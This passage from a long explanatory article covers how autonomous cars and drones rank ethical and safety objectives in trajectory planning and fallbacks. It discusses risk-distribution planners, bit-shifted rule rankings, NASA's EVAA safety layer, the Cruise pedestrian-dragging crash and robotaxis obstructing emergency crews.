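Choosing between these methods is an ethical decision. Moving from A to B adds 0.0015 to the outsiders' risk and cuts the occupants' risk by 0.020, and moving from B to C changes both risks by the same amounts again. A strict ranking rules out both exchanges, equal weights allow both, and the rule that keeps everything close to the best option allows only the first. If each figure is the chance of one death, 2,000 such emergencies would on average kill 18 outsiders and 100 occupants under A, 21 and 60 under B, and 24 and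 20 under C. A designer could defend B by arguing that people outside the car should face only a limited amount of extra risk to protect those inside. But that argument is about what outsiders are owed, and an engineer shouldn't settle it by choosing a convenient rounding method.

Designers also need to justify the width of the tolerance. If it allows for noisy estimates, it should shrink as the sensors and predictions improve, but better sensors are no reason to change a tolerance chosen because small differences in risk are considered morally unimportant.

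A tolerance band of fixed width also causes a problem outside emergencies. When a car passes a cyclist, the risks may be a few in a billion, so a tolerance of 0.002 treats every option as equally safe for outsiders, and the car chooses based on its occupants' safety. A car designed to put outsiders first would then put its occupants first almost all the time, which could breach the German and EU rules against doing so. Bands that widen as the risk grows avoid this.

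### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 journal paper by Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, describes a planner that calculates the risk to every road user under each trajectory. The planner discards trajectories that are too dangerous when possible, then uses a weighted sum to choose among the rest.

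The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users may go, and the spread of its predictions gives the probability. A statistical model fitted to American crash data estimates the harm, with separate versions for protected road users, such as car occupants, and unprotected ones, such as cyclists. It uses the masses and speeds of both parties, the angle of the impact and the part of the vehicle hit, but not age or sex.

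Mass matters because it affects how much each party's speed changes in a collision. If a 1,900 kg car hits a cyclist from behind at 5 m/s above her speed, and she and her bicycle together weigh 100 kg, her speed changes by 4.75 m/s and the car's by only 0.25 m/s.

Each trajectory's risk to a person is the highest value at any moment. The team chose this because the risks of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. But driving close beside a cyclist for ten seconds therefore scores the same as doing so for one second, if the peak risk is the same.

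The planner then applies a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a trajectory above this limit only if it has no valid alternative. If overtaking a cyclist is too risky, for example, the car stays behind. The planner compares valid trajectories by adding up penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress. When no trajectory is valid, it compares them on risk alone. This limit is close to the threshold that Huemer discusses, except that the car can exceed it when it has to.

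The cost for risk has four parts:

cost = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − w₁D

- B is the average risk across all road users, so reducing it reduces the total.
- E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which favours an equal distribution.
- M is the greatest possible harm to anyone, regardless of how likely it is, raised to a power of at least one. The power reduces its influence, because harm is below one.
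- D is a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger. It adds up each person's risk multiplied by a responsibility score from zero to just under one.

(The formula in the preprint repeats B in its last term, but the text describes D.) A road user can receive a responsibility score for breaking traffic rules, driving a heavy vehicle, or having had more room to avoid the crash, as the rear driver does in most rear-end collisions. Together with the maximum acceptable risk, these make up the paper's five ethical principles.

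In the emergency with manoeuvres A, B and C, C has both the lowest average risk and the smallest difference in risk. But the two terms can conflict. Suppose one trajectory gives two people risks of 1% and 3%, while another gives them both 3%, and the greatest possible harm is the same. The first has an average of 2 points and a difference of 2, for a total of 4. The second has an average of 3 and no difference, for a total of 3. A planner that weights the terms equally would choose the second, tripling one person's risk without helping anyone. A designer can prevent this by first removing any trajectory that, compared with another available one, raises someone's risk without lowering anyone else's.

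The team gave the deduction for responsibility, D, the same weight as the average risk, B, so that putting a responsible person in more danger would never improve a trajectory's ranking. This works only if D, like B, is divided by the number of road users, but the preprint's formula for D does not include this division. In a scene with four road users, someone with a responsibility score of one half would add a quarter of her risk through B and subtract half of it through D. If only these two terms counted, putting her in more danger would improve the trajectory's ranking.

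### Who gained in the simulations

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways in several countries. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the team designed others to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and they gave the other principles equal weights. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

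Everyone's risk fell when the planner took risk into account. The ethical planner left the car's own risk about the same as the selfish planner did, but significantly lowered the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These results cover the 100 highest risks in each group, since nearly all the others were close to zero. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car because a collision hurts them more.

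The crashes in the simulation give weaker support, because the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes the discrepancy to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in its risk model. The team judged the planner by the same kind of risk estimates that the planner used to choose trajectories. The harm in crashes is a more independent test, but it needs a much larger sample. The team's university announced that it would next test the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR, and said that the algorithm could not guarantee accident-free traffic (TUM, 2023).

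Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. For example, minimising average risk can conflict with equality, and M may rule out the trajectory with the lowest average risk because of a terrible but extremely unlikely crash. Weighting the principles produces an answer in such cases, but the planner's team leaves the final weights to future studies and public agreement, so the ethical disagreement remains in the choice of weights.

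Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that a fall in total crashes can hide a shift of danger onto pedestrians and cyclists. Britain's overall safety targets would also allow such a shift. Hölzer also argues that cars should by default brake rather than swerve in a crash. Uncertainty is some reason to favor braking, since it reduces the force of an impact even if the planner has misjudged who is most at risk.

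### Risk from other people's point of view

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk using the automated car's information. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* objects that other road users may have much less information about the car than it has about them. A car coming out of a driver's blind spot can predict her path well, but she may not know it is there. The car would then rate cutting in front of her as safe, even though it would look dangerous to her.

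The study's planner therefore calculates two risks for each pair of vehicles. The first uses the automated car's uncertainty about the other vehicle, and the second uses an estimate of the other driver's uncertainty about the car. The researchers ran the planner in three modes, which minimised the car's own risk, everyone else's risk or the average of the two. They used 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions, and repeated the runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other drivers.

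When the car minimised the average risk instead of only its own, its risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7%, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. The combined risk was equal or lower in every comparison. Minimising only other people's risk gave the highest combined risk, because it put the car in much more danger. It also reduced the distance travelled at T-junctions by up to 11%, compared with about 1% when the car minimised the average.

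The mode that used the average adapted sensibly at a merge. When other drivers could predict the car's behaviour well, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles. Otherwise, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind them.

The percentages are based on the model's own risk scores, however, not on crash counts. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of it are still at an early stage. Surprising a driver is dangerous mainly because the driver may brake or swerve, but the simulated vehicles did not react to the car, so the simulation can't establish how much harm the planner would prevent.

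### Setting the maximum acceptable risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* does not set a value for the maximum acceptable risk, but notes that authorities already do so indirectly through speed limits and minimum distances. It suggests the current safety of human drivers as a starting point, but says the public will probably accept automated cars only if they are significantly safer than that.

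The average risk for human drivers is hard to turn into a limit for one manoeuvre. Most of a trip involves very little risk, and a few seconds of overtaking may account for a large part of the total. If every second had the same limit, a car might never overtake, even on a trip far safer than average. A limit on only the whole trip would let the car expose a single cyclist to nearly all of the permitted risk. A designer could cap the risk to any one person, set a target for the average trip, and check the total across the fleet separately.

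A car behind a cyclist re-estimates the risk of overtaking many times a second, and each estimate is noisy. If the car pulls out as soon as one estimate falls below the limit, it will tend to do so when noise has made the risk look too small. Requiring the estimate to stay below the limit for a second or two would reduce this error.

### A person or a bag

Detection may also be uncertain. A dark shape in the lane could be a plastic bag or a person lying down. If it is a person, the rule against hitting people applies. If it is a bag, the rules against braking sharply and leaving the lane are more relevant.

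The simplest software passes only the most likely label to the planner. If an object is 98% likely to be a bag and 2% likely to be a person, the planner treats it as a bag and drives over it, without accounting for the chance that it is a person.

Passing on the probabilities solves this but brings back the question of how small a risk to ignore, as in the skier case, where nobody knows whether the absolute rule applies. If any chance that an object is a person triggers the top rule, the car brakes hard for every piece of litter, and some of the drivers behind will hit the car.

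Comparing expected harm gives a more reasonable answer. Suppose that driving over a person would kill them 80% of the time, and that braking hard has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a death in the traffic behind. The expected harms are equal when the chance that a person is in the road is one in 800. If that chance is 2%, driving on causes 0.016 expected deaths and braking causes 0.001, so the car should brake. When the road behind is empty, the car should brake at much lower probabilities, because nobody behind is at risk. A fixed cutoff such as 1% doesn't account for this difference.

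A fixed cutoff is also inconsistent in the way Huemer describes. If a car may drive over anything with less than a 1% chance of being a person, it may drive over ten objects with a 0.9% chance each, even though the chance that at least one of them is a person is almost 9%.

The Munich planner has separate harm models for protected and unprotected road users, but it accounts for uncertainty only about where they will go, not about what they are. A natural extension would be to calculate the harm under each possible label and weight it by the label's probability. The result would depend on how accurate the detector's probabilities are. If 1% of the objects the detector rates as 0.1% likely to be people are in fact people, the car will drive on in cases where it should brake.

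The car often doesn't have to decide immediately. The survey by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues includes the partially observable Markov decision process, which models machines that have limited information about their surroundings. Such a machine assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities with every new measurement, and can choose an action partly because it will reveal more.

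For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) detects the shape 45 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 14 metres to stop, so it can wait about two seconds before it has to brake hard. Slowing down gently in the meantime gives it more time to observe the shape and puts the drivers behind at little risk. A planner that compares only driving on with braking hard would miss this option, so the designer should make sure the planner also generates trajectories that slow down gently.

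## Making a machine follow the ranking in real time

Every extra trajectory takes time to generate and score. A planner that starts over ten times a second has 100 milliseconds to find a trajectory, check it and send it to the controls. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in that time.

A ranking can determine which of two trajectories is better, but the planner still has to find good ones. A three-second plan that sets steering and acceleration every tenth of a second consists of 60 numbers. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible plans, far too many to try.

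Optimisation software usually works by following the slope of a single score towards lower values. Debreu's result means that a strict ranking often has no such score. Many of the violation measures also jump suddenly or stay flat, so they lack a useful slope at those points. A car can often pass an obstacle on the left or the right while every path in between hits it, so software that starts with a path on one side may never find one on the other.

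### Solving one objective at a time

Suppose a designer ranks clearance from people above lane keeping, and lane keeping above comfort. Each violation has four levels, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and three of the possible trajectories score as follows:

| Trajectory | Clearance | Lane keeping | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The most direct method handles the objectives one at a time, in order of rank. The solver first minimises the clearance violation, and the lowest possible value is 1. It adds this value as a constraint, which excludes B, and then minimises the lane violation. The lowest possible value is now 3, which it also adds as a constraint. Finally, it minimises discomfort among the remaining trajectories and selects A.

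This method follows the ranking exactly if every step succeeds, but it requires a separate search for each objective, and each search has more constraints than the last. Halder and colleagues tried the method with 12 driving rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took 4.9 seconds on average, or about 0.4 seconds per rule. It found no trajectory in 51.3% of the scenarios.

The failures are partly due to the solver, which generated trajectories at random and discarded any that missed the values it had already fixed, so it could easily run out of trajectories. A solver that handles constraints directly might fail less often. Robots that coordinate many joints use a similar step-by-step method a thousand times a second or more, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. But each step is a much simpler problem for them,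 with no separate left and right solutions to search.

### Comparing a batch of trajectories

A planner can instead generate a batch of trajectories, score them, and eliminate them one objective at a time, from the highest-ranked objective to the lowest. In the example, the planner eliminates B on clearance, finds A and C tied on lane keeping, and chooses A on comfort. With 1,000 trajectories and 12 objectives, it computes at most 12,000 scores. It can compute many of them in parallel and skip the lower-ranked objectives for any trajectory it has already eliminated.

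This method works with any violation measure, even a jagged one, and each extra objective adds only one score per trajectory. But it can only choose from the trajectories in the batch. If the candidates are half a metre apart sideways and the only acceptable gap is 20 centimetres wide, the planner will miss the gap more often than not.

Some planners build trajectories piece by piece, like route-finding software, and discard bad partial trajectories early. This works only if the violation of each rule adds up along the path. Halder and colleagues point out that this isn't true of many driving rules. For example, if a car has left its lane, a planner can't tell from half a trajectory whether the car will return to it.

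### Turning the ranking into one number

Halder and colleagues write the violation levels side by side as the digits of one number, as in the broken-down vehicle example. Their software does this in binary, which computers handle very quickly. Two binary digits can represent four levels, so A becomes 01 11 00, which is 28 in decimal. C becomes 01 11 10, or 30, and B becomes 10 00 00, or 32. The planner chooses A because it has the lowest number.

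Multiplying the three levels by 16, 4 and 1 gives the same numbers. Multiplying by a power of two moves the binary digits to the left, so engineers call the method bit-shifting.

Halder and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One rule uses "always" to require that whenever an ambulance is close, the car has moved aside and is driving slowly. Software can use such a formula to calculate a number that is positive when a trajectory meets the rule and negative when the trajectory breaks it. The ranking of the 12 rules starts with the car's physical limits, followed by avoiding collisions and then making way for ambulances, and ends with keeping to a schedule.

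The size of the negative number is the team's combined measure of a violation's distance and duration. In the driving tests, the measure was set so that each extra 0.2 seconds outside the lane counted as much as another metre over the line. In a scenario with an approaching ambulance, a planner that measured only the duration of violations moved aside, drove off the road and never came back. The planner with the combined measure pulled over and soon returned to its lane.

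The levels don't have to be equally wide, and different rules can have different numbers of them. In the driving tests, the physical limits and the collision rule each had two levels, kept or broken, and the other ten rules had 32 levels each. The whole ranking therefore fits into 52 binary digits, and the usual computer format for decimals can store 53 exactly. Longer rankings need special number formats, which are widely available.

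Two values are too few for collisions, because once a crash is unavoidable, the planner moves on to the ambulance rule without considering how severe the crash will be. Four levels of severity would have needed only one more binary digit. Halder and colleagues note that designers may choose other levels.

Like any tolerance, coarse levels can change which trajectory ranks first. The team measured this effect on 10,000 random variations of a simple mathematical problem with eight ranked rules. As the total number of levels rose from 8 to 160, the extra violation caused by rounding fell sharply. In one of these problems, giving the higher-ranked rules more levels worked best when the total was small, but an even split was better from about 40 levels upwards.

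A bit-shifted score still jumps from level to level, so the planner can't follow its slope. Instead, it starts with a guess, generates random variations on the guess's steering and acceleration, and simulates each one. It then shifts the guess towards the variations with the lowest scores and repeats with smaller variations. In the driving tests, it ran 20 rounds, starting with 1,000 variations and ending with 100, or about 11,000 in all.

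### How well the single number works

In the 1,750 traffic scenarios, bit-shifting took 0.38 seconds on average, about one-thirteenth as long as solving the objectives one at a time. When both methods found a trajectory, the two trajectories were almost equally good.

This is a large improvement, but it isn't yet fast enough for a car. The simulated car moved in steps of 0.2 seconds, and the planner needed nearly 0.4 seconds to plan each step on a powerful workstation. A simulation can be paused while the planner runs, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel more than five metres in that time. Faster hardware or fewer random variations might solve the problem, though with fewer variations the planner would be more likely to miss a good trajectory.

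Halder and colleagues compared their solver with five others, each of which found a better, lower-scoring trajectory in 7% to 26% of the scenarios. The planner doesn't always choose the best trajectory according to its own ranking, and it can't detect when it has failed to. The simulations also assumed that other vehicles would keep their current velocity. In one test, an impatient driver suddenly pulled out in front of the car, which had to brake hard. The team plans real-world tests.

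### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

An earlier method from Xiao and colleagues treats every rule as a limit the car must obey and gives up limits only when necessary. It uses control barrier functions, which restrict how quickly the car may approach a boundary.

For example, suppose a car has 10 metres more clearance from a pedestrian than it needs, and a designer lets this margin shrink by at most half its current size per second. The car may close in at up to 5 m/s. With 2 metres to spare it may close in at up to 1 m/s, and with nothing to spare it may not come any closer. As long as the car can stay within this limit, its clearance never falls below what it needs. Steering and braking change a car's position only indirectly, so the full method also limits how quickly the closing speed may change.

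At any given moment, these limits are simple enough for a standard solver to handle in less than 0.01 seconds. The difficulty comes when no combination of steering and braking satisfies them all. The method then works through the ranked classes of rules. With three classes, it goes in this order:

1. Keep every rule.
2. Relax the lowest class.
3. Relax the middle class but keep the lowest.
4. Relax both of these.
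5. Relax the top class, first alone and then together with the others.

The planner stops as soon as it finds a feasible trajectory, and it still penalises violations of the relaxed rules. It tries the combinations of relaxed classes in binary counting order (000, 001, 010 and so on), so the method is close to bit-shifting with only two levels per class. But bit-shifting scores each trajectory once, whereas this method may have to search again for every combination. Three classes have 8 combinations, and the dozen or so ranked groups that nuTonomy's engineers expected to need would have 4,096.

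Xiao and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenarios. In one, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car in front of the automated vehicle. When the researchers relaxed only the lowest-ranked rule, on minimum speed, the method found a feasible trajectory in which the vehicle stopped behind the parked car. They thought this might be undesirable, so they also relaxed the lane-keeping rule, and the vehicle drove around.

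The algorithm had followed its ranking correctly, but the ranking was missing an objective. In the parked-car rulebook of Censi and colleagues, a rule against getting stuck behind an obstacle ranks first. If Xiao and colleagues had included such a rule above lane keeping, their planner would have driven around the obstacle without help.

### Giving up some strictness for speed

In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, engineers at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, instead sort the rules into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. They give each tier a much heavier weight than the one below, and the solver minimises the weighted total in a single search.

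The controller replans ten times a second, so each cycle has 100 milliseconds. The solver stops after 90 milliseconds and returns the best plan it has found so far. Even with this limit, the slowest cycle in simulations of 150 recorded Waymo scenarios took 104 milliseconds, though the median was 28. The engineers don't claim that the controller can guarantee its timing.

The drawback is that lower tiers can outweigh higher ones. The solver squares each violation before weighting it, so small violations receive very small penalties. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a missing metre of clearance and 1 point for a jolt, a missing centimetre adds only 0.1 points, and the controller will give up that centimetre to avoid the jolt. Penalties without squaring can prevent this if the weights are large enough, but the engineers found that squaring made the solver much more reliable.

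Grouping the rules also means that all the rules in a tier share one allowance at each moment, and the controller is penalized only for the largest violation. Once the car is too close to another road user, it can also cross the edge of the road without extra penalty, as long as the second violation is numerically no larger than the first. That seems a poor way to save computing time in the safety tier, where a second violation may put somebody else at risk.

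On 16 rules for safety and traffic law, the controller complied almost as often as a replay of the human drivers, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. It did worse on some rules, complying 2.9 points less often than the humans with the rule against driving on surfaces not meant for vehicles and 2.3 points less often with the speed limit. Most of these failures came in the hardest scenarios, where a ranking matters most.

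Every cycle, the controller records how far it has broken each rule. After a near miss, an investigator can use this record to check whether the controller reduced clearance to improve comfort, and adjust the weights.

### A separate safety layer in aircraft

NASA leaves the main flight software unchanged and puts the ranking in a separate safety layer, an approach engineers call run-time assurance. A small, predictable program monitors a complex one, takes over when the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary, and then returns control. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents this approach as an alternative to proving in advance that the complex program is safe.

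The idea has already worked with human pilots. F-16 fighters carry a system that briefly locks out the pilot and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. NASA credits it with saving 11 pilots.

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) extends this to several hazards. It has separate safety monitors for terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and so on. Mark Skoog told Aviation Week that a single monitor for everything would be as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system. Instead, the monitors compete for control:

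1. Each monitor predicts whether the aircraft is about to cross its boundary.
2. It uses a set of "rules of behavior" to calculate the consequence if it does not get control.
3. A selector called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor that reports the worst consequence.
4. When the danger has passed, control returns to the mission software or the pilot.

The Moral Compass has no built-in values. Skoog said the weights should come from a regulator, or whoever else has authority over the place where the aircraft flies. A delivery drone could therefore follow one set of rules over open country and load another when it enters a city's airspace.

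NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* describes the project's own ranking, which puts human safety first, then property, then finishing the mission. An uncrewed aircraft may destroy itself to avoid a crewed one. Skoog's slides for *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* accordingly class a collision in the air as a loss of life and a collision with the ground as a loss of property. This makes sense for a small drone over empty land, but for an air taxi with passengers, hitting the ground is also a loss of life, so the weights would have to change with the aircraft.

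Choosing the monitor with the worst consequence is quick and easy to check, but it may not produce the best manoeuvre. If a drone is about to hit another aircraft and has a cliff on its right, the air-traffic monitor takes control and might command a right turn, although climbing would avoid both dangers. The later design, as Skoog diagrams it, addresses this with a manoeuvre selector that also receives a list of manoeuvres that are not viable, which makes the system somewhat like a planner that compares trajectories.

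### What NASA tested in simulation and in flight

The project planned to fly EVAA on the HQ-90, a vertical-takeoff drone weighing about 120 pounds, but the pandemic stopped the flights. The team worked from home and connected the real flight computer to a desktop flight simulator. One engineer flew with a joystick while EVAA intervened whenever it detected danger.

NASA later reported that the pandemic had kept the team from completing its flight tests. In simulation, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration for small drones. Its forced-landing system chose sites in rural and wilderness areas at least as well as a pilot could by sight. These results mostly show how well individual monitors work and provide less evidence of whether the Moral Compass chooses well between them.

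An early version of EVAA began flight tests on a small drone in May 2017. According to Skoog, these tests included a conflict between the ground-collision monitor and the airspace monitor, with a 600-foot obstacle next to a no-fly zone. The slides list this as an accomplishment but give no success rate.

A later version flew on Sikorsky helicopters between March 2022 and October 2023. Aerospace America reported that it served as "middleware" that let collision-avoidance software take control of an S-76 at the appropriate time. The flights used scripted encounters, mainly to test two other programs, one for avoiding imminent collisions and one for planning routes. They show that such software can safely take over a full-size aircraft with pilots on board, but are weak evidence about ranking competing hazards.

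### Building the ranking into a learned planner

If a neural network does the driving, designers can build a ranking into its training, into the choice among the trajectories it proposes, or into a final check on its output.

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The reward is usually a single number, so it has the same problems as any weighted sum. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) instead gives the network a separate reward for each objective and a ranking of the objectives. The network learns to estimate each action's effect on each objective separately, and uses the ranking both during training and when it drives.

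This prevents gains in comfort from offsetting losses in safety in the reward. But the network's estimates are still approximate, so a strict ranking needs a tolerance here too, which risks creating cycles in the ranking.

Other planners learn by following the slope of a score, which makes a strict ranking hard to use. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) trains a diffusion planner, which starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a trajectory. Each rule has a smooth penalty that is close to zero when the car complies and grows roughly with the square of the violation. Breaking the collision rule by five centimetres adds a penalty of about 0.01, by half a metre about 1, and by a metre about 4. The planner rescales these penalties and combines them into one objective.

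A bit-shifted score could not replace this objective. Most small changes to a trajectory leave every violation at the same level, so the score doesn't change and provides no gradient for training. Gradient-based training therefore favours smooth costs and weights. A strict ranking is easier to apply afterwards, when the planner has complete trajectories to compare.

Learning can also help a ranked planner look further ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road before a no-overtaking sign. If the planner looks only a few seconds ahead, every step of the manoeuvre complies with the rules until the car is close to the sign. By then, the car may not have room to finish overtaking or fall back without breaking a rule. A network trained on the later consequences can steer the car back into its lane well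 before the sign, which avoids the conflict without changing the ranking.

### Choosing among proposals and filtering the result

A strict ranking fits most easily between the network and the controls. The network might propose 20 trajectories, and a separate program would score them on 12 objectives in order of rank, eliminating the worse trajectories as it goes. That takes at most 240 scores, and an engineer can change the ranking without retraining the network.

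The result can only be as good as the best proposal. Ordinary human driving includes few emergencies, so a network trained on it may propose 20 versions of the same gentle stop when the car needs to swerve. Designers can reduce this problem by always adding a few trajectories of their own, such as braking as hard as possible in the lane and braking while steering to either side.

A final filter works more like NASA's safety layer. It checks the chosen trajectory against a few limits and blocks any trajectory that breaks one. Only this option of the three can also work with a finished network that outputs steering commands directly, though the filter must first predict where those commands will take the car.

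A limit in the filter outranks everything in the planner, whether or not the designer intended it. Suppose the planner ranks avoiding a pedestrian above staying behind a solid line, but the filter blocks every trajectory that crosses the line. The planner chooses to cross the line to avoid a pedestrian, the filter rejects the manoeuvre, and the car hits the pedestrian. As a partial solution, Halder and colleagues propose that a separate verification system or a human operator should approve trajectories that deliberately break a rule, and that without approval the car should carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

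When no such manoeuvre exists, even a limit on collisions will reject every option. The filter should therefore use the same ranking to compare the planner's trajectory with its own backup, and block the trajectory only if the backup is better.

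## Choosing a fallback when the machine cannot carry on

A backup trajectory usually ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering association whose terms much of the industry uses, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car may need one because a sensor has failed, it has hit something, or its software can no longer interpret the scene.

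The name is a little misleading, because the definition covers the risk of a crash but not the other harm a stopped car can do. A car that stops across the doors of a fire station is stable, stopped and unlikely to crash, so it meets the definition even if somebody dies in a burning flat because a fire engine could not get out.

### Whom each fallback protects

A car that can't finish its trip has roughly four options, which expose different people to danger.

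| Fallback | Mainly protects | May endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Anyone in front of, beside or under the car | Occupants, drivers coming up behind, anyone waiting for an ambulance stuck in the queue |
| Pull over | Occupants and the traffic behind | Cyclists and pedestrians near the kerb, anyone under the car |
| Continue to a safer place | Occupants and the traffic at the first location | Everyone along the way, if the fault affects sensing or braking |
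| Wait for remote staff | Anyone whom a wrong automatic decision would hurt | Everyone exposed while the car waits |

The danger of stopping in the lane depends mostly on the speed of the traffic behind. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph, and about 104 metres from 65 mph. Nearly everyone on a straight city street will see a stopped car from 26 metres away, but on a freeway at night, some drivers won't see a car stopped just past the top of a hill until they are closer than 104 metres.

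Pulling over carries its own risk because the car has to move, often across a cycle lane, using the same sensors that may have caused the problem. Continuing further makes sense only if the fault leaves the important functions intact. A car with a failed side radar can probably drive slowly to the next exit, while one with failing brakes should stop immediately with whatever braking it has left. No fixed order of the four options works everywhere, because stopping in the lane is dangerous on a railway crossing but almost always right when somebody may be lying next to a wheel.

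A car waiting for remote staff still needs a fallback in the meantime, and usually it stands where it is. This can work well for one car but cause problems when a hundred do it at once. During power outages in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many driverless cars stopped in the street. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm, and that so many asked at once that the answers came late. Suppose ten staff each take 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute, so if 200 cars ask at the same time, the last one waits ten minutes.

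SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, and other city agencies told regulators that the effect of these stoppages on emergency crews was difficult to measure. They argued that preparing for the next emergency mattered more than establishing that effect exactly, and that the demands on a company should grow with its fleet. A Californian law that takes effect in July 2028 adopts part of this approach. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), manufacturers will need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. That capacity helps only if enough people are on shift to answer. Designers can also shorten the queue for remote help by letting a car proceed without confirmation when the question is easy, such as whether a dark traffic light at an empty junction is out of order.

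### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A California State Assembly committee paper gives this outline. The details come from the recall report that Cruise filed with the federal safety regulator that November, and from a technical report that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent:

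1. The robotaxi braked, but too late, and hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).
2. Its software had the wrong position for her at the moment of impact, and classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car.
3. The car stopped. It then set off again to pull over, which was its normal response to a side collision.
4. It dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped for good.

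A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them.

The car made a perception error when it misjudged the woman's position and misclassified the impact. According to the recall report, the choice of minimal risk condition depended on the characteristics of the collision. Pulling over was the correct response under that rule given the wrong classification, and it would have been sensible if the car had only clipped a wing mirror.

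The rule also ranked the objectives wrongly, because it treated the most likely label as certain. The car had recorded a collision, had tracked a pedestrian beside it moments earlier, and could no longer locate her reliably, which should have been enough to keep it stopped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that standing in a city lane for a few minutes has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a death, and that driving off with a person under the car has a one in five chance of killing them. Moving is then safer only if the chance that somebody is there is below one in 20,000, and the software can rarely justify an estimate that low just after the car has hit something it can't identify.

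The risks of staying stopped and moving are closer to equal on an unlit freeway. If staying stopped there has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a death, moving is safer once the chance that a person is trapped falls below one in 200. A car in this situation should have a person check its camera images before it moves, and a company that runs cars on freeways should have someone available to do this within seconds.

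Correcting either the perception error or the ranking would have prevented the dragging in this crash, but only correcting the ranking would also prevent it in a future crash where the cameras can't see the victim. Neither correction would have prevented the first impact. The recall covered 950 vehicles and changed the collision software so that a car would stay where it was in a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

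Regulators learned about the fallback late because Cruise left the dragging out of its first account. An official who knew only about the impact would have asked whether the car braked soon enough, but would have had no reason to ask what it did after stopping. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay California's utilities regulator the maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information about the crash.

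### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

The Cruise crash suggests that a driverless car should stop and stay stopped when it is unclear whether moving is safe, but a car that does this near a burning building can block a fire engine.

Driverless cars were already obstructing emergency crews before the crash. In a filing that criticised the state's approval of Waymo's service, SFMTA reported that driverless cars had driven over fire hoses, interfered with emergency scenes or otherwise impeded crews more than 50 times by 7 August 2023. Later that month, according to the California State Assembly paper, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The state's only formal tool was to suspend or revoke the company's permit, so officials instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in its fleet.

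Three years later, the problem had spread well beyond one city. NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, wrote to developers on 8 July that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and summoned developers to meetings by the end of the month.

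NHTSA documented "multiple instances" but gave no count, so the letter doesn't show whether the rate per mile was rising or the fleets had grown. Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that emergency officials in San Francisco and Austin described driverless fleets, and Waymo's in particular, as "backsliding". These officials see the failures first hand, but not the thousands of times a robotaxi gets out of the way unnoticed. Better figures may come from California, where the state's utilities regulator, CPUC, also licenses robotaxi services. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded what companies must report about each stoppage.

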